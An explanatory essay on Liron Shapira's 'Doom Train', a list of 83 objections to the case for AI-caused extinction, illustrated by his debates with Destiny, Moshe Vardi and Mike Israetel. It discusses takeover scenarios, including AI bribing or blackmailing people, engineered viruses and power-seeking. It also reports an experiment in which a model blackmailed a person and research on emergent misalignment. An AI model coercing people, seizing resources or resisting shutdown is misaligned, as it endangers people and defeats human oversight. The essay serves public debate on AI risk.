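# The Doom Train: Liron Shapira's list of exits from the argument for AI doom

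## What the Doom Train is and where it came from

The Doom Train is a way of laying out the argument that superintelligent AI will probably destroy humanity. It pictures the argument as a railway line, where each stop is a reason someone might give for rejecting the conclusion. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast and YouTube show Doom Debates, asks skeptics where they get off. He holds that anyone who finds none of these reasons convincing should think catastrophe is likely.

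Shapira is a startup founder and software engineer who has been reading Eliezer Yudkowsky for 20 years, according to his short biography in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (Shapira, 2026). Yudkowsky is the writer most closely associated with the claim that a superintelligent AI would, by default, kill everyone. Shapira recalled in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a July 2025 crossover with the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 as a 20-year-old student. He accepted the argument but, until ChatGPT, assumed there were decades to spare.

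Shapira started Doom Debates in mid-2024. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) says he looks for the smartest and best-informed guests he can find, asks why they don't put the chance of doom at 50% or more, as he does, and tries to change their minds. He belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that lobbies governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and he cheerfully calls his own work fearmongering because he thinks the public is much less afraid than it should be. The Doom Train is therefore a debating tool made by someone who thinks none of its exits is justified.

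### The argument and its stops

Shapira asks every guest for their P(doom), their estimate of the probability of doom, usually by some date. Doom here means human extinction caused by AI, though some speakers also count a permanent loss of human control. Shapira's own definition is wider. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira (2026) described doom as losing more than 99% of all the value the future could have held, then offered a definition he thought might be cleaner, a future with less value in it than the present. On that reading, it would still be doom if a few humans survived but had no say over anything.

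Shapira's P(doom) is about 50%, which he treats as a rough figure. In July 2025 he said 50% by 2040, and in 2026 he was saying 50% by 2050. In his February 2026 talk, he allowed that one could use the whole range from 10% to 90%. A guest who says 12% sounds sane to him, but he considers 0.01% a serious error of overconfidence, and he says 50% partly to signal how far off he thinks such a guest is.

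In rough outline, the argument is that AI companies are on course to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or beats people at all significant cognitive tasks, and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable than any human. High intelligence can go with almost any goal, good or bad (the orthogonality thesis). Agents with very different goals will still seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence). Nobody yet has a reliable method of aligning an ASI, that is, making it pursue what its makers or humanity intend. There may also be little time to correct mistakes, because an AI that improves itself could become more capable very fast ("foom"). Together, these claims describe an ASI with the wrong goals that would seek the resources humans have and be able to take them.

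A skeptic can reject the argument by denying any one of those claims. A stop is a claim that would block the argument if it were true. Shapira words the stops as a skeptic would, so the premise that AGI is near becomes the stop "AGI isn't coming soon".

On The Bayesian Conspiracy, Shapira gave a version with five stops. In order, a person can get off by thinking that superintelligence won't arrive any time soon, that there isn't much room above human intelligence, that very smart AIs might simply become moral, that they might have no interest in power, or that alignment will be hard but humans will manage it, as they have managed other things. Shapira says the economist Robin Hanson gets off at the first stop, because Hanson has watched several waves of AI enthusiasm end in disappointment and can easily imagine another century without superintelligence.

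In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, Shapira (2026) sorted the stops more coarsely, into two groups. About half amount to "it can't kill everybody" and the other half to "it won't, even if it can". The first group includes the question of how much room there is above human intelligence, and the second includes whether smart AIs turn out moral. The division is useful because people who sound equally relaxed about AI often have reasons from different groups.

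### From a phrase to a list of 83

Shapira told the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts that he was "originally going to call the show Doom Train". If he remembered correctly a year later, he probably had the train in mind before the first episode came out in mid-2024.

Some of the thinking behind the train appears in Shapira's debate that first summer, in August 2024, with David Pinsof, a social scientist and co-creator of the game Cards Against Humanity. The show's own notes on it are collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. Pinsof thought that people who predict doom were making a lot of questionable assumptions, and he saw himself as poking holes in them. Shapira rejected that description. He thinks doom is the "default expectation" of anyone who understands some basic things about intelligence. The whole train depends on his view that people who expect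 survival are the ones who must explain why.

The name appears in the notes to an episode of 8 October 2024 with Keith Duggar, co-host of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Shapira writes that he and Duggar compared their views on several "popular stations on the 'doom train'", including orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He doesn't explain the phrase, which suggests he had already been using it for a while.

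By December he was taking it onto other people's shows. In an interview with Gaëtan Selle of The Flares, a French YouTube channel, which Shapira reposted on 27 December 2024, one chapter bears the title "The Train of Apocalypse". It lasts a little over four minutes and comes just before a chapter on which intellectuals reject the argument. (The grander wording may just be a translation from French.)

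The full list came on 7 June 2025, in an episode that Shapira billed as "83 stops where you could get off the 'Doom Train'". The title also included the words "poking holes", an image Pinsof had used the previous summer, though Shapira may not have had Pinsof in mind. In the show notes carried by another directory, Metacast's *Doom Debates*, Shapira defines the train as "the series of claims and arguments involved in concluding that P(Doom)" from superintelligence is high, and promises to finally show the whole track. The episode runs for 28 minutes, which leaves about 20 seconds per stop, enough to name an objection and briefly mention a reply. The list, sorted into eleven groups, therefore works as an index to the debate, while the actual arguments are in the longer episodes.

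After that, the train became a regular part of the show. Two days later the show released a live session from Manifest 2025, a conference popular with forecasters, in which Shapira tried to find out where attendees got off the train. By 2026 the train had a horn sound effect and a place in the set behind him.

It is hard to say how much of the metaphor is Shapira's own. When he described it on The Bayesian Conspiracy, co-host Steven Zuber replied that he, too, had asked people at parties where they get off the train. The image of getting off a train of thought is easy to come up with, but Shapira plainly did the work of writing down 83 places to get off.

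### A lattice drawn as a line

In the same conversation, Shapira qualified the metaphor, saying the train is really "a lattice work of arguments" and isn't linear. He didn't explain the difference, but it affects what a stop can do.

Each claim on a line depends on the one before it, so a passenger who gets off by rejecting one claim can ignore all the later ones. Claims in a lattice support one another in several directions, some stand alone, and more than one path leads to the same conclusion.

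Unlike a passenger on a real train, someone can get off the Doom Train at several stops, because they can have more than one reason to reject the argument. Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who has debated Shapira twice, puts his P(doom) at practically zero. Shapira told him that he gets off at "Not every stop, but multiple stops". Israetel believes that an ASI would keep humans around because it could learn so much from a living civilization. He also believes that for years it would need humans to mine its metals and run its factories. These beliefs are largely independent, so if Shapira talked him out of the first, Israetel could still expect to survive the next decade because of the second.

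There is also more than one path to doom, and the best example is a change in Shapira's own view. He used to treat foom as the central issue and dismiss worries about unemployment. Then he had the computer scientist David Duvenaud on the show. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Duvenaud co-wrote, describes how people could lose control step by step as AI takes over the work that gave them their economic leverage. Shapira still expects foom, but he came away thinking that there is a very slippery slope even without it. So "there will be no foom" isn't quite a stop any more, because it rules out only the fast route. The flat list of 83 gives it the same standing as "Nobody will build ASI this century", a much stronger claim that rules out both routes for as long as it holds.

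Shapira's explanation isn't entirely consistent. Right after calling the train a lattice, he said that to be convinced that doom is likely, a person must first be convinced of "all these other dependent claims". That requirement fits a line rather than a lattice, in which a person could reject some of the claims and still conclude that doom is likely.

Shapira says that none of the stops convinces him, yet he puts the probability of doom at 50%. He explained that most of the other half consists of futures in which people pause AI or superintelligence doesn't get built. If he were certain that superhuman AI was coming, he would raise his estimate to about 75%. A pause is an odd sort of exit, though, because it would halt AI development without refuting any step of the argument, and the people who want one mostly want it because they accept the argument.

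Shapira admits that guests hardly ever change their minds. He sees the show as a way to record each person's pattern of exits in the lattice. He calls this pattern "doom DNA" and compares recording it to sequencing a genome or splitting a lamp's light into its spectrum. He lets people who are new to the subject raise objections in any order. With guests, he tries to go through the stops systematically so that he can compare their patterns.

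### Earlier maps of the same argument

Others had covered this subject before Shapira. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that building AGI will end in disaster, and Shapira recommended it to newcomers in the notes to his own 15-minute introduction to AI doom in November 2024. It's a strange choice for them, because Yudkowsky assumes that his readers already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true, and tells everyone else to find a different introduction. His list therefore starts past the stops where many of Shapira's guests get off the train. Most of it is about why alignment is so hard, above all because the first serious failure may also be the last.

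Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected objections to the argument for doom in "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. She sets out the argument in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad, and so the future will probably be bad. She then lists the gaps she sees, often describing how the world might look if a given gap mattered. Some of these gaps are also stops on the Doom Train, under different names. For instance, both lists include the question of how much room there is above human ability.

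Grace and Shapira differ over who has the burden of proof. For Grace, a gap counts against the case as soon as someone points it out, because the case hasn't established what it was supposed to. For Shapira, an unproven premise does little to weaken the argument until a skeptic is willing to assert the opposite. He thinks a reasonable person believes in doom by default, and he has called the stops "Hopium", hope taken as a drug. A reader who doesn't share that default can accept his whole list and still think he has the burden of proof backwards.

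A reader can agree with Yudkowsky's list or Grace's without committing to anything. Shapira adds a question for the skeptic to answer, "Where do you get off?" A good answer is a crux, meaning a belief that, if it changed, would change the person's conclusion. On Apple Podcasts, a *Doom Debates* episode with the researcher Michael Timothy Bennett has a chapter whose title combines this question with the phrase "Identifying The Cruxes of Disagreement".

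The answers can be more informative than the P(doom) figures they are meant to explain. Suppose two guests both say 2%, but one thinks superintelligence is centuries away, while the other expects it within five years and trusts it to be kind. The shared figure doesn't show that they disagree with each other about as much as either disagrees with Shapira. The question works less well for someone who has moderate doubts about ten of the premises but no firm objection to any. That person may have a good reason for a low P(doom) but no single stop to name.

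## The stops and what each one claims

Shapira sorts the 83 stops under eleven headings. Liam Robins, a mathematics student who debated him at Manifest, infers in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that anyone who doesn't believe in doom must accept at least one of the eleven claims. That is roughly right, though two of the headings don't block any step of the main argument.

| Heading | What it would block |
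| --- | --- |
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | The arrival of AGI in the near future |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | The move from AGI to ASI |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | ASI's ability to take what humans have |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | The orthogonality thesis |
| 5. We have a safe AI development process | The failure to catch a dangerous AI in time |
| 6. AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | Foom |
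| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | Instrumental convergence |
| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | The lack of a reliable way to align an ASI |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | A separate route to doom, open even if alignment works |
| 10. Unaligned ASI will spare us | The step from wrong goals to dead humans |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | No event; it is a complaint about method |

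Evidence about today's systems bears on the claims about timing, alignment and how far intelligence can exceed the human level. It can't settle whether an unaligned ASI would spare people, or whether aligned ones would keep the peace, because no ASI exists to observe. The dispute about moral goodness is partly philosophical, and the one about epistemology is almost entirely so.

### Whether ASI will come, and what it could do

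According to the chapter times on Metacast, Shapira spent three and a half minutes of the June 2025 episode on "AGI isn't coming soon" and about one minute each on physical threats, moral goodness and safe development. Timing probably attracts more separate objections than the others do. The best one is that AI systems still do some things badly, and could improve at coding and exams for decades without acquiring some other ability needed to run a company or overthrow a government.

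In the comments on *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario*, a transcript from his show, Shapira wrote that he had no real stance on whether the best guess was 2026, 2027, 2030 or 2035. A long delay wouldn't refute the rest of the argument, but it would give people a better chance of solving alignment. In *He Leads a Top AI Research Program*, a June 2026 episode with Kevin Zhu, who founded the research mentorship program Algoverse, Shapira said he would start to like humanity's odds given a hundred years and lots of retries.

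Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence against the idea that AI has stalled. In *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*, a May livestream, Shapira explained how a GPT model had resolved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Such results are weaker evidence about when AI will match people at everything else. A computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually easy for AI to practice on, and most jobs have no comparable check. A skeptic can accept the Erdős result and still expect AGI to take decades.

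The same result counts against the idea that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, at least in mathematics. A better version of that stop is that superhuman intelligence needn't bring vast power. Alexander Campbell, a former quantitative trader who debated Shapira in March 2025, takes this view and appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. The political commentator Richard Hanania suggests more simply, in Doom Debates' *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, that intelligence has diminishing returns.

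Shapira answers this kind of doubt with the example of Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign. Bloomberg had tens of billions of dollars and could buy the best human advice, but he dropped out early. Shapira told Zhu that an ASI campaign manager could have taken Bloomberg, or anyone else who made it onto a televised debate stage, to first place. Zhu found this plausible but wouldn't commit, because it depends on how far strategy can close the gap between candidates. Zhu's caution seems right. Proving theorems shows that a machine can out-think people, but nobody has measured how many votes or factories that would get it.

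The third heading includes the stop "It's just math", which Shapira attributes to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In the longer form that Shapira put to Zhu, AI has no arms or legs, so in the worst case people can shoot it or turn it off. He replied that an AI wouldn't need robots, because it could get humans to work for it by paying, bribing or blackmailing them. This is a good answer to the crude version, since software already acts in the world through email and bank accounts. It is a weaker answer to Israetel's argument that an ASI would need human miners and factory workers for years. However many people such an AI could bribe, it would lose the labor it depends on if it killed everyone, though this protects people only until robots can do the work.

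### Whether a smarter mind is a better one

The best support for "Intelligence yields moral goodness" is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are moral facts, a very capable reasoner should be able to discover them as it discovers mathematical facts. It might then see that killing everyone is wrong and choose not to do it.

Shapira answers with the orthogonality thesis. Zhu added that an AI may understand morality and still not want to act on it. The usual human example is a psychopath, who can know exactly what other people consider wrong and not care. Psychopaths came up when Shapira went through the stops with Robins in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

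Moral realism therefore isn't enough to get a skeptic off the train. The skeptic also has to believe that any sufficiently rational mind that recognizes a moral truth is moved to act on it, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. The moral truth also has to favor keeping humans around. Zhu remarked that humans aren't very moral either, and an ASI with excellent values might look at how people treat animals and conclude that humans aren't worth keeping.

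The economics writer Noah Smith made a different argument against orthogonality. As Shapira tells it, Smith thought that every agent seeks bliss, so a superintelligence would look for the AI equivalent of heroin. Shapira replied that it might prefer other things, since some humans would turn heroin down and are no less intelligent for it.

Shapira's own case has a gap, though. He asked Zhu to agree that someone could plausibly build an ASI that would prefer to eliminate humanity. Even if that's true, it doesn't show how often training would produce such an ASI, which an estimate of P(doom) requires. A caller named Will came close to this objection on the April 2026 livestream that Shapira later posted in *Bernie Sanders Goes Doomer*. Will didn't find it extreme to expect an AI that tries not to kill people. Shapira thought Will was relying on an intuition that an AI would feel it owed its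 creators a chance to debug it. He thought the AI would just act on whatever preferences it started with.

Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on insecure computer code, a very narrow kind of bad behavior, and found that it became misaligned in general. Zhu's group later got a similar effect just by putting bad examples in the prompt. The model's intelligence did not protect its values, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But an optimist could argue that if bad conduct spreads from one area to the rest, good conduct may too, and a fairly small amount of decent training might shape a model's whole character. That would be a reason to think alignment is feasible, but not that intelligence produces goodness on its own.

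### Careful developers and a manageable pace

The natural case for "We have a safe AI development process" is that AI companies test their models, employ alignment researchers, and have obvious reasons not to lose control of their products. People who find this persuasive often add that humanity has handled dangerous technology before. In the comments on *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, a post of highlights from Shapira's debate with Hanson, nuclear weapons and biosafety came up as models of success. Someone replied by rejecting both examples and attributing half of the credit for society's survival so far to luck.

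Shapira's main objection is that learning from mistakes only works if we survive them. He compares AI to a fighting robot that is coming after its owner, who forgot to train it to obey the off signal. He told Zhu that AI able to improve itself beyond human level is probably less than ten years away, and that a bad enough failure would prevent the research that might have fixed it.

"AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace" overlaps heavily with the safe development stop. Whether a process is safe depends on how much time it has, and people tend to accept both stops because they expect to notice trouble and deal with it. At Manifest, Shapira moved from safe development to manageable pace after 17 seconds. Still, either claim could be true without the other. A company might work carefully and still be outrun by its own system within weeks, or it might be careless through twenty years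 of slow progress.

The streamer Destiny told Shapira that he hadn't yet seen anything that looked like a threat to humanity. Shapira didn't dispute that impression, but claimed that the trajectory would go up and up and then completely reverse. Destiny also gave the common-sense case for this stop, which is that people usually have a lot of time to act once they recognize a problem, though he said AGI might be different.

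Even a long run of steady progress would be weak evidence against Shapira, because the path he predicts looks like a good outcome until shortly before it ends. He may be right about that, but it means that almost nothing anyone could observe beforehand would show he's wrong.

### Whether an AI would want to conquer anything

A skeptic can defend "AI won't try to conquer the universe" by arguing that a powerful AI might have no goals of its own, goals that happen to suit people, or bad goals that are too modest to threaten anyone. Hanania thinks an AI would seek power only if a programmer built that in. This makes some sense, because humans are ambitious partly because evolution favored ancestors who won status and territory, and language models didn't evolve that way.

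Shapira replies with instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable agent will seek power even if nobody builds that drive into it, because it will notice that power is useful. He told Zhu that the more useful an AI becomes, the stronger its drive to take power-seeking actions without asking first.

Some evidence counts against the idea that AI has no goals. In February 2025 Shapira devoted an episode to a paper in which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found that models such as GPT-4 had coherent preferences. Zhu brought up an Anthropic experiment in which a model had access to emails revealing that someone was having an affair. He recalled that the model resorted to blackmail about 70% of the time when it could. Shapira noted that Anthropic's researchers had set up the situation on purpose. The experiment shows that a model will sometimes coerce a person to get its way,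 but it doesn't show that a model would want to control a planet.

How strongly instrumental convergence applies depends on the AI's goal. An AI that schedules meetings needs access to some calendars, and conquering the world would be an extremely risky way to get it. An AI that wants as much as possible of something, whether computing power or paperclips, can always use more resources. Cases in between are harder to judge. An AI with a modest goal might still want to be sure of achieving it, which would give it some reason to remove anyone able to switch it off. Whether it tried would depend on how it weighed the risk of failing. Nobody knows what goals training will give an ASI, so we can't tell from theory alone how common the dangerous cases would be.

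Shapira's side has the stronger argument about ambition. If a thousand ASIs are content with what they have and one isn't, the ambitious one will end up with most of the resources unless the others stop it. So the skeptic has to show either that every powerful AI will be unambitious or that the well-behaved ones will stop the rest. AI companies aren't trying to build unambitious systems, because customers pay for agents that pursue long projects without giving up.

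### Solving superalignment

Optimists at this stop argue that alignment has gone better than people feared. In a 2023 debate that Shapira reposted in *AI Alignment Is Solved*, the researcher Quintin Pope argued that the problem was basically solved. The episode's links include InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions using human ratings of its answers. Such models learn human concepts from human writing, and then need comparatively little further training to behave decently. If that remains true, an ASI built the same way might behave decently too.

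One stop that Shapira says people "really love" is the chain of aligned AIs, in which researchers align an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to align a slightly smarter one, and so on. Zhu thought this was defensible but would be very hard, and pointed out that the field of scalable oversight studies how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems. Shapira had argued in a May 2025 episode that early AIs lose control of later ones. The chain could fail if nobody notices that an early model's goals are slightly wrong, and that model passes the flaw on to the next one it helps design.

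A critic in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) complained that almost all concrete proposals for aligning a superintelligence have known catastrophic flaws. As far as the critic could tell, Anthropic's plan was to try every method it had on its models and hope that this was good enough. Shapira makes a similar point with OpenAI's superalignment team. In 2023 the company gave itself four years to solve the problem, which he took as a public admission that existing methods wouldn't scale, and in 2024 it disbanded the team. However, the breakup is weak evidence about the problem itself, since Shapira's own theory is that it resulted from a struggle between factions in the company.

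Zhu and Shapira disagree less than the wording of the stop suggests. Zhu thought current research points in the right direction but isn't there yet. Shapira doesn't think superalignment is impossible, but he called success a "Hail Mary", mostly because he thinks the people working on it have few retries and will probably run out of time.

### Peace after alignment

"Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace" assumes that the main argument for doom has already failed. An aligned ASI does what its makers intend, but its makers may intend something terrible, or several groups may each have an obedient ASI and go to war. Roko Mijic, a longtime member of the online community LessWrong, believes that alignment is easy but that chaos and fighting around superintelligence still pose a high near-term risk of extinction.

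This makes "Superalignment is a tractable problem" an odd stop. Mijic accepts it and stays on the train. Someone who expects peace after alignment but doesn't expect alignment also stays on. A skeptic needs both claims to get off here, even though Shapira lists them separately.

Shapira thinks the dangers that remain after alignment include misuse, which he discusses separately from rogue AI in *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, along with a scenario in which a bioweapon kills people. He also has a more general worry, now one of his three main claims: "Even with aligned ASI, the equilibrium is lethal" (Shapira 2026, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*). The notes to that episode link to Hanson's idea of a "dream time", a period of slack before resources tighten.

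Competition could end the slack even if nobody wishes humans harm. Suppose some owners of ASIs spend part of their wealth on keeping people comfortable, while others put everything into growth. Eventually the second group owns nearly everything, and little of it goes to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar outcome arising through the labor market.

Optimists can reply that obedient ASIs would also be very good at verifying treaties and spotting an engineered virus early, and that great abundance would leave less to fight over. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, discussed how AI could give humans more control on the show in April 2025. *Who Was Liron Shapira Before Doom*, Shapira's repost of an older interview, has a chapter on "d/acc", Vitalik Buterin's proposal to develop defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones. All of this depends on defense keeping up with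 attack, which is far from certain in biology, where one release may be enough. A single dominant ASI could impose peace by force, but everyone else would then be at the mercy of whoever commanded it. People who count a permanent loss of human control as doom might not see that as an escape.

### Mercy from an unaligned ASI

Israetel's idea that a curious ASI would keep people around to study them belongs under "Unaligned ASI will spare us", and Shapira points out that Elon Musk has said much the same. Zhu doesn't rule this out but considers it unlikely and wouldn't rely on it. Shapira thinks a superintelligence that doesn't already value humanity won't spare it. Curiosity would offer little protection anyway, because it gives an ASI a reason to keep some humans, perhaps in conditions that suit the study, but no reason to leave them the Earth.

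A more promising argument relies on law. Unaligned AIs would want to trade with one another, trade needs rules, and the same rules might protect humans. Shapira compares this to mice that have written laws. Humans might respect the laws at first, but would sooner or later take the mice's land anyway.

The analogy is a little unfair because AIs would start out inside our legal system, whereas mice never had one for humans to join. An AI that expects stronger AIs to come later also has a selfish reason to uphold a rule against robbing the weak. But the AIs could equally well agree on a rule that protects only AIs. Zhu expected human usefulness to sustain the arrangement only for a while. Even if it lasted, the outcome might count as doom under Shapira's broad definition.

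### Objections to the reasoning, and the last two stops

Shapira groups complaints about how people arrive at a high P(doom) under "AI doomerism is bad epistemology". One is that nobody can put a probability on doom. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Shapira responded in the notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that this misunderstands the basics of Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and changes with the evidence. Zhu agreed that anyone can quantify uncertainty about anything. This answers the complaint that nobody can give a probability, but Kapoor and Narayanan can accept that Shapira has a degree of belief and still deny that a government should act on it.

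The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein raised a different objection, which Shapira summarized as saying that every doom prediction so far has been wrong. Zhu saw some merit in it. But nobody could be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any record of such predictions could contain only failures. The failures are still some evidence about how reliable the people who make such predictions tend to be.

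None of these objections could stop an ASI from killing anyone, just as an astronomer's bad reasoning doesn't make an asteroid miss. They can remove a person's reasons for believing doom is likely, but they aren't reasons to believe it is unlikely.

The last two stops Shapira gave Zhu don't deny doom either. The first is that China will build ASI as fast as it can no matter what, which is an objection to pausing. If anything, a race makes doom more likely. Shapira asked Zhu about a country pausing first, then resuming once China had shown for a month that it wasn't pausing too. Zhu said this would rely heavily on being able to tell whether China was pausing.

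People who get off at the final stop accept Shapira's whole prediction but think AI killing everyone would be good, or at least acceptable, because human existence has negative or almost no moral value. Shapira doubts that whatever replaced humanity would be worth having, and compares it to a plant that has taken over every garden in the world, which is probably a weed. Zhu could imagine accepting a successor with human values and better morals if the transition were peaceful and far in the future, but not one that arrived by 2050 and killed people now alive.

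## How the train is used in debates

An episode of Doom Debates normally opens with a jingle and the question "What's your P(Doom)?" After the guest gives a number, Shapira goes through the stops one at a time and asks whether the guest agrees with each. When the guest agrees with one, Shapira disputes it and may spend a long time on it. Near the end, he often asks for the number again.

Shapira hardly ever gets through the whole list. Thirty-seven minutes into *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End* (Shapira, 2026), he mentioned that fifty stops remained. To save time in his 2026 debates, he tends to ask first whether AI could kill everyone, hoping for a quick yes, and then whether it would.

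Shapira wants a double crux with each guest, in which each side says what would change their mind and lets the other attack it. He told the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts that most people would rather score points or protect their egos. He prepares hardest for the guests he cares about most. Before meeting Robin Hanson, he reviewed Hanson's work and then played Hanson in a practice debate to check that he could argue the other side convincingly.

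With newcomers, who can object in any order, he might just say that he thinks AGI is coming soon and that we aren't prepared for it, then ask what they think. This suits a party, where most people don't want to discuss the subject in depth.

In the October 2024 debate with Keith Duggar, Shapira used the stations mainly as points of comparison. He later put more weight on finding a guest's exit. Doom Debates advertised the episode with Richard Hanania as a chance to find out where Hanania gets off the train.

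### How Destiny accepted most of the steps

Destiny began by putting the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years below 1%, and said he hadn't read deeply on either side. He then accepted nearly everything Shapira put to him. He thought AI might come to perceive things that humans can't conceive of. He agreed that enough digital minds working on a way to destroy us would probably find one. He didn't expect intelligence to make them kind, since humans are intelligent and still farm animals. Shapira then asked whether he'd give doom at least 1% over the next ten years, and Destiny said it was probably lower.

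Someone can consistently believe that every step is possible but the whole sequence is very unlikely. Destiny often granted only that something might be true. But he said he was "literally just kind of vibing it out" from what he had seen so far, and didn't claim to have reached his number by weighing the steps.

When Destiny did give a reason, it was that people would react in time. He argued that the world saw two atomic bombs and decided not to use any more. If an AI did something comparably alarming, governments could look for the heat and power lines of secret data centers and bomb them. Shapira replied that a superintelligence might not need a data center. He thinks a 2026 MacBook could run a superintelligence, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The brain is evidence that intelligence needn't use much power, but not that anyone will soon know how to fit a superintelligence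 on a laptop. Shapira also replied, more convincingly, that by then people may like their AIs too much, and earn too much from them, to shut them down. Destiny later made a similar point, noting how hard it is to ban phones even in schools.

Destiny named his stop fifty-two minutes into the debate. He hopes for a disaster bad enough to scare every country but too small to destroy any of them. Shapira called this a reasonable hope. When people ask Shapira how humanity survives, he usually says that we're smart enough to hit the off button. So the two hope for much the same thing, but they disagree about how likely such a warning is to come in time.

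Destiny's other answers don't fit a P(doom) below 1%. He put the chance of a major warning in the next five to ten years at 15–25%, and was 90% confident that people would then get AI under control. The remaining 10% chance of failure implies a P(doom) of 1.5–2.5%, before counting any catastrophe that comes without a warning. Later he said that a serious hack or a physically destructive event would raise his P(doom) by 20 or 30 points. A consistent estimate already allows for possible future evidence, so a 15% chance of a 20-point rise accounts for three points by itself.

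Destiny gave these figures reluctantly, so they shouldn't be given much weight. Still, when Shapira asked one last time, he raised his estimate to 5% over the next twenty years, about what his own answers implied. He then said that conceptually he was pretty much where he had been before. That seems right, because he had changed his number to fit beliefs he mostly held already.

### Moshe Vardi: not doomed, but screwed

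In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, from March 2026, Shapira had to work to get a number from his guest, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who has spent almost fifty years getting machines to reason. Vardi said doom isn't well defined, and preferred to ask whether humanity would still be here in a thousand years. If the economy grew by 2.1% a year for that long, he argued, everyone would be a billionaire, which a finite planet couldn't support. In that sense he thinks we're doomed unless we change how we live.

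Shapira kept asking Vardi how likely extinction was by 2050. Thirteen minutes after the first question, Vardi agreed to "less than one percent". He put the chance of humanity being "screwed" at about 50%, describing a future in which people lose their jobs and much of the purpose that came with them, and politics gets even more bitter.

Vardi didn't get off at the early stops. He sees no reason why a machine couldn't be more intelligent than a person. He would bet against this happening by 2030, but wouldn't bet against it happening by 2050. He objected, however, that today's AI has no wants of its own. Shapira tried to get around this by asking what would happen if a person supplied the want. If a hacker got into a network of data centers equivalent to a hundred million geniuses and typed "Kill all humans", could the network do it?

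Vardi answered that people wouldn't build such a data center without protections. They have arranged nuclear weapons so that no one person can launch them, and have negotiated treaties to lower the risk. Shapira asked him to suppose that the data center existed anyway and obeyed whoever typed the command. Vardi still wouldn't say whether it would succeed, because so much else would have to go wrong first.

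Shapira's question was fair, because AI's power and human prudence are separate matters. But Vardi had already said where he gets off the train, which is that people will take precautions. The nuclear comparison is the weak part of his argument, because governments keep launch systems away from the public, whereas AI companies, as Shapira had pointed out to Destiny, make money by giving their systems more and more access to the world.

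Vardi did change his mind about how doom might happen. He had always pictured an AI deciding to get rid of people. During the conversation he said he was "kind of revising my beliefs", and began to describe humans causing the disaster with AI as the means, for instance if China and the United States put AI in charge of their nuclear forces. His estimate didn't go up, so comparing only the numbers would miss this change. He ended by saying that even 1% was too high, since he wouldn't drive from Houston to Austin at that risk.

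### Mike Israetel's many exits

Israetel's first appearance, in *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (Shapira, 2025), lasted two and a quarter hours, and much of it concerned his idea of a curious ASI. When he returned in May 2026, he gave his P(doom) as a "bunch of zeros repeating". Shapira referred viewers to the earlier episode for the curiosity argument and asked whether AI could kill everyone.

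Israetel thought it could, and said an AI might manage it by the early to mid 2030s, with an engineered virus or with tiny drones that enter people's airways while they sleep. By 2040 he expects AI to be as far ahead of us as our society is ahead of people in biblical times. He thinks AI will be much more powerful than Vardi does, yet his P(doom) is even lower, almost entirely because he believes such an AI wouldn't want to do it.

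Shapira compared an AI to a car whose engine, a general ability to achieve goals, will go wherever someone steers it. He said a programmer who accidentally flipped a minus sign could send a very powerful engine to the wrong place. Israetel said that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant and notice the mistake. He added that if one wrong sign could redirect it, people could use the same weakness to stop it.

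Israetel has a point that it's strange to imagine a machine that is brilliant at everything except checking its own work. But the machine would check its work against its own goals. Shapira's example was a serial killer who asks himself whether he should really be strangling someone and decides that he should. Israetel's reply therefore applies to an AI that has the right goals and makes a mistake, but not to one that understands what people meant and has different goals. He also argued that a single rogue AI would have to fight all the others.

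Israetel came closest to giving up a stop when he and Shapira discussed trade. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by trading even with someone who is worse than you at everything. Shapira objected that the principle assumes you can't simply take your partner's island and build your own factory there. Israetel granted that by 2040 human labor would be worth very little to an ASI. He then argued that the ASI would leave us alone anyway, because space has far more resources.

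Shapira said it was "weird" to get off at so many stops at once. Israetel replied that this was why his probability of doom was so low, since he gave each stop about a 1% chance of being mistaken and multiplied those chances together. Neither changed his mind, but they established that they barely disagree about what AI will be able to do, even though Shapira put the probability of doom at 50% and Israetel put it close to zero.

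### Live versions, long and short

At Manifest in June 2025, Shapira took a live audience through all eleven groups of stops. He found out where people got off but had little time to argue about any one stop.

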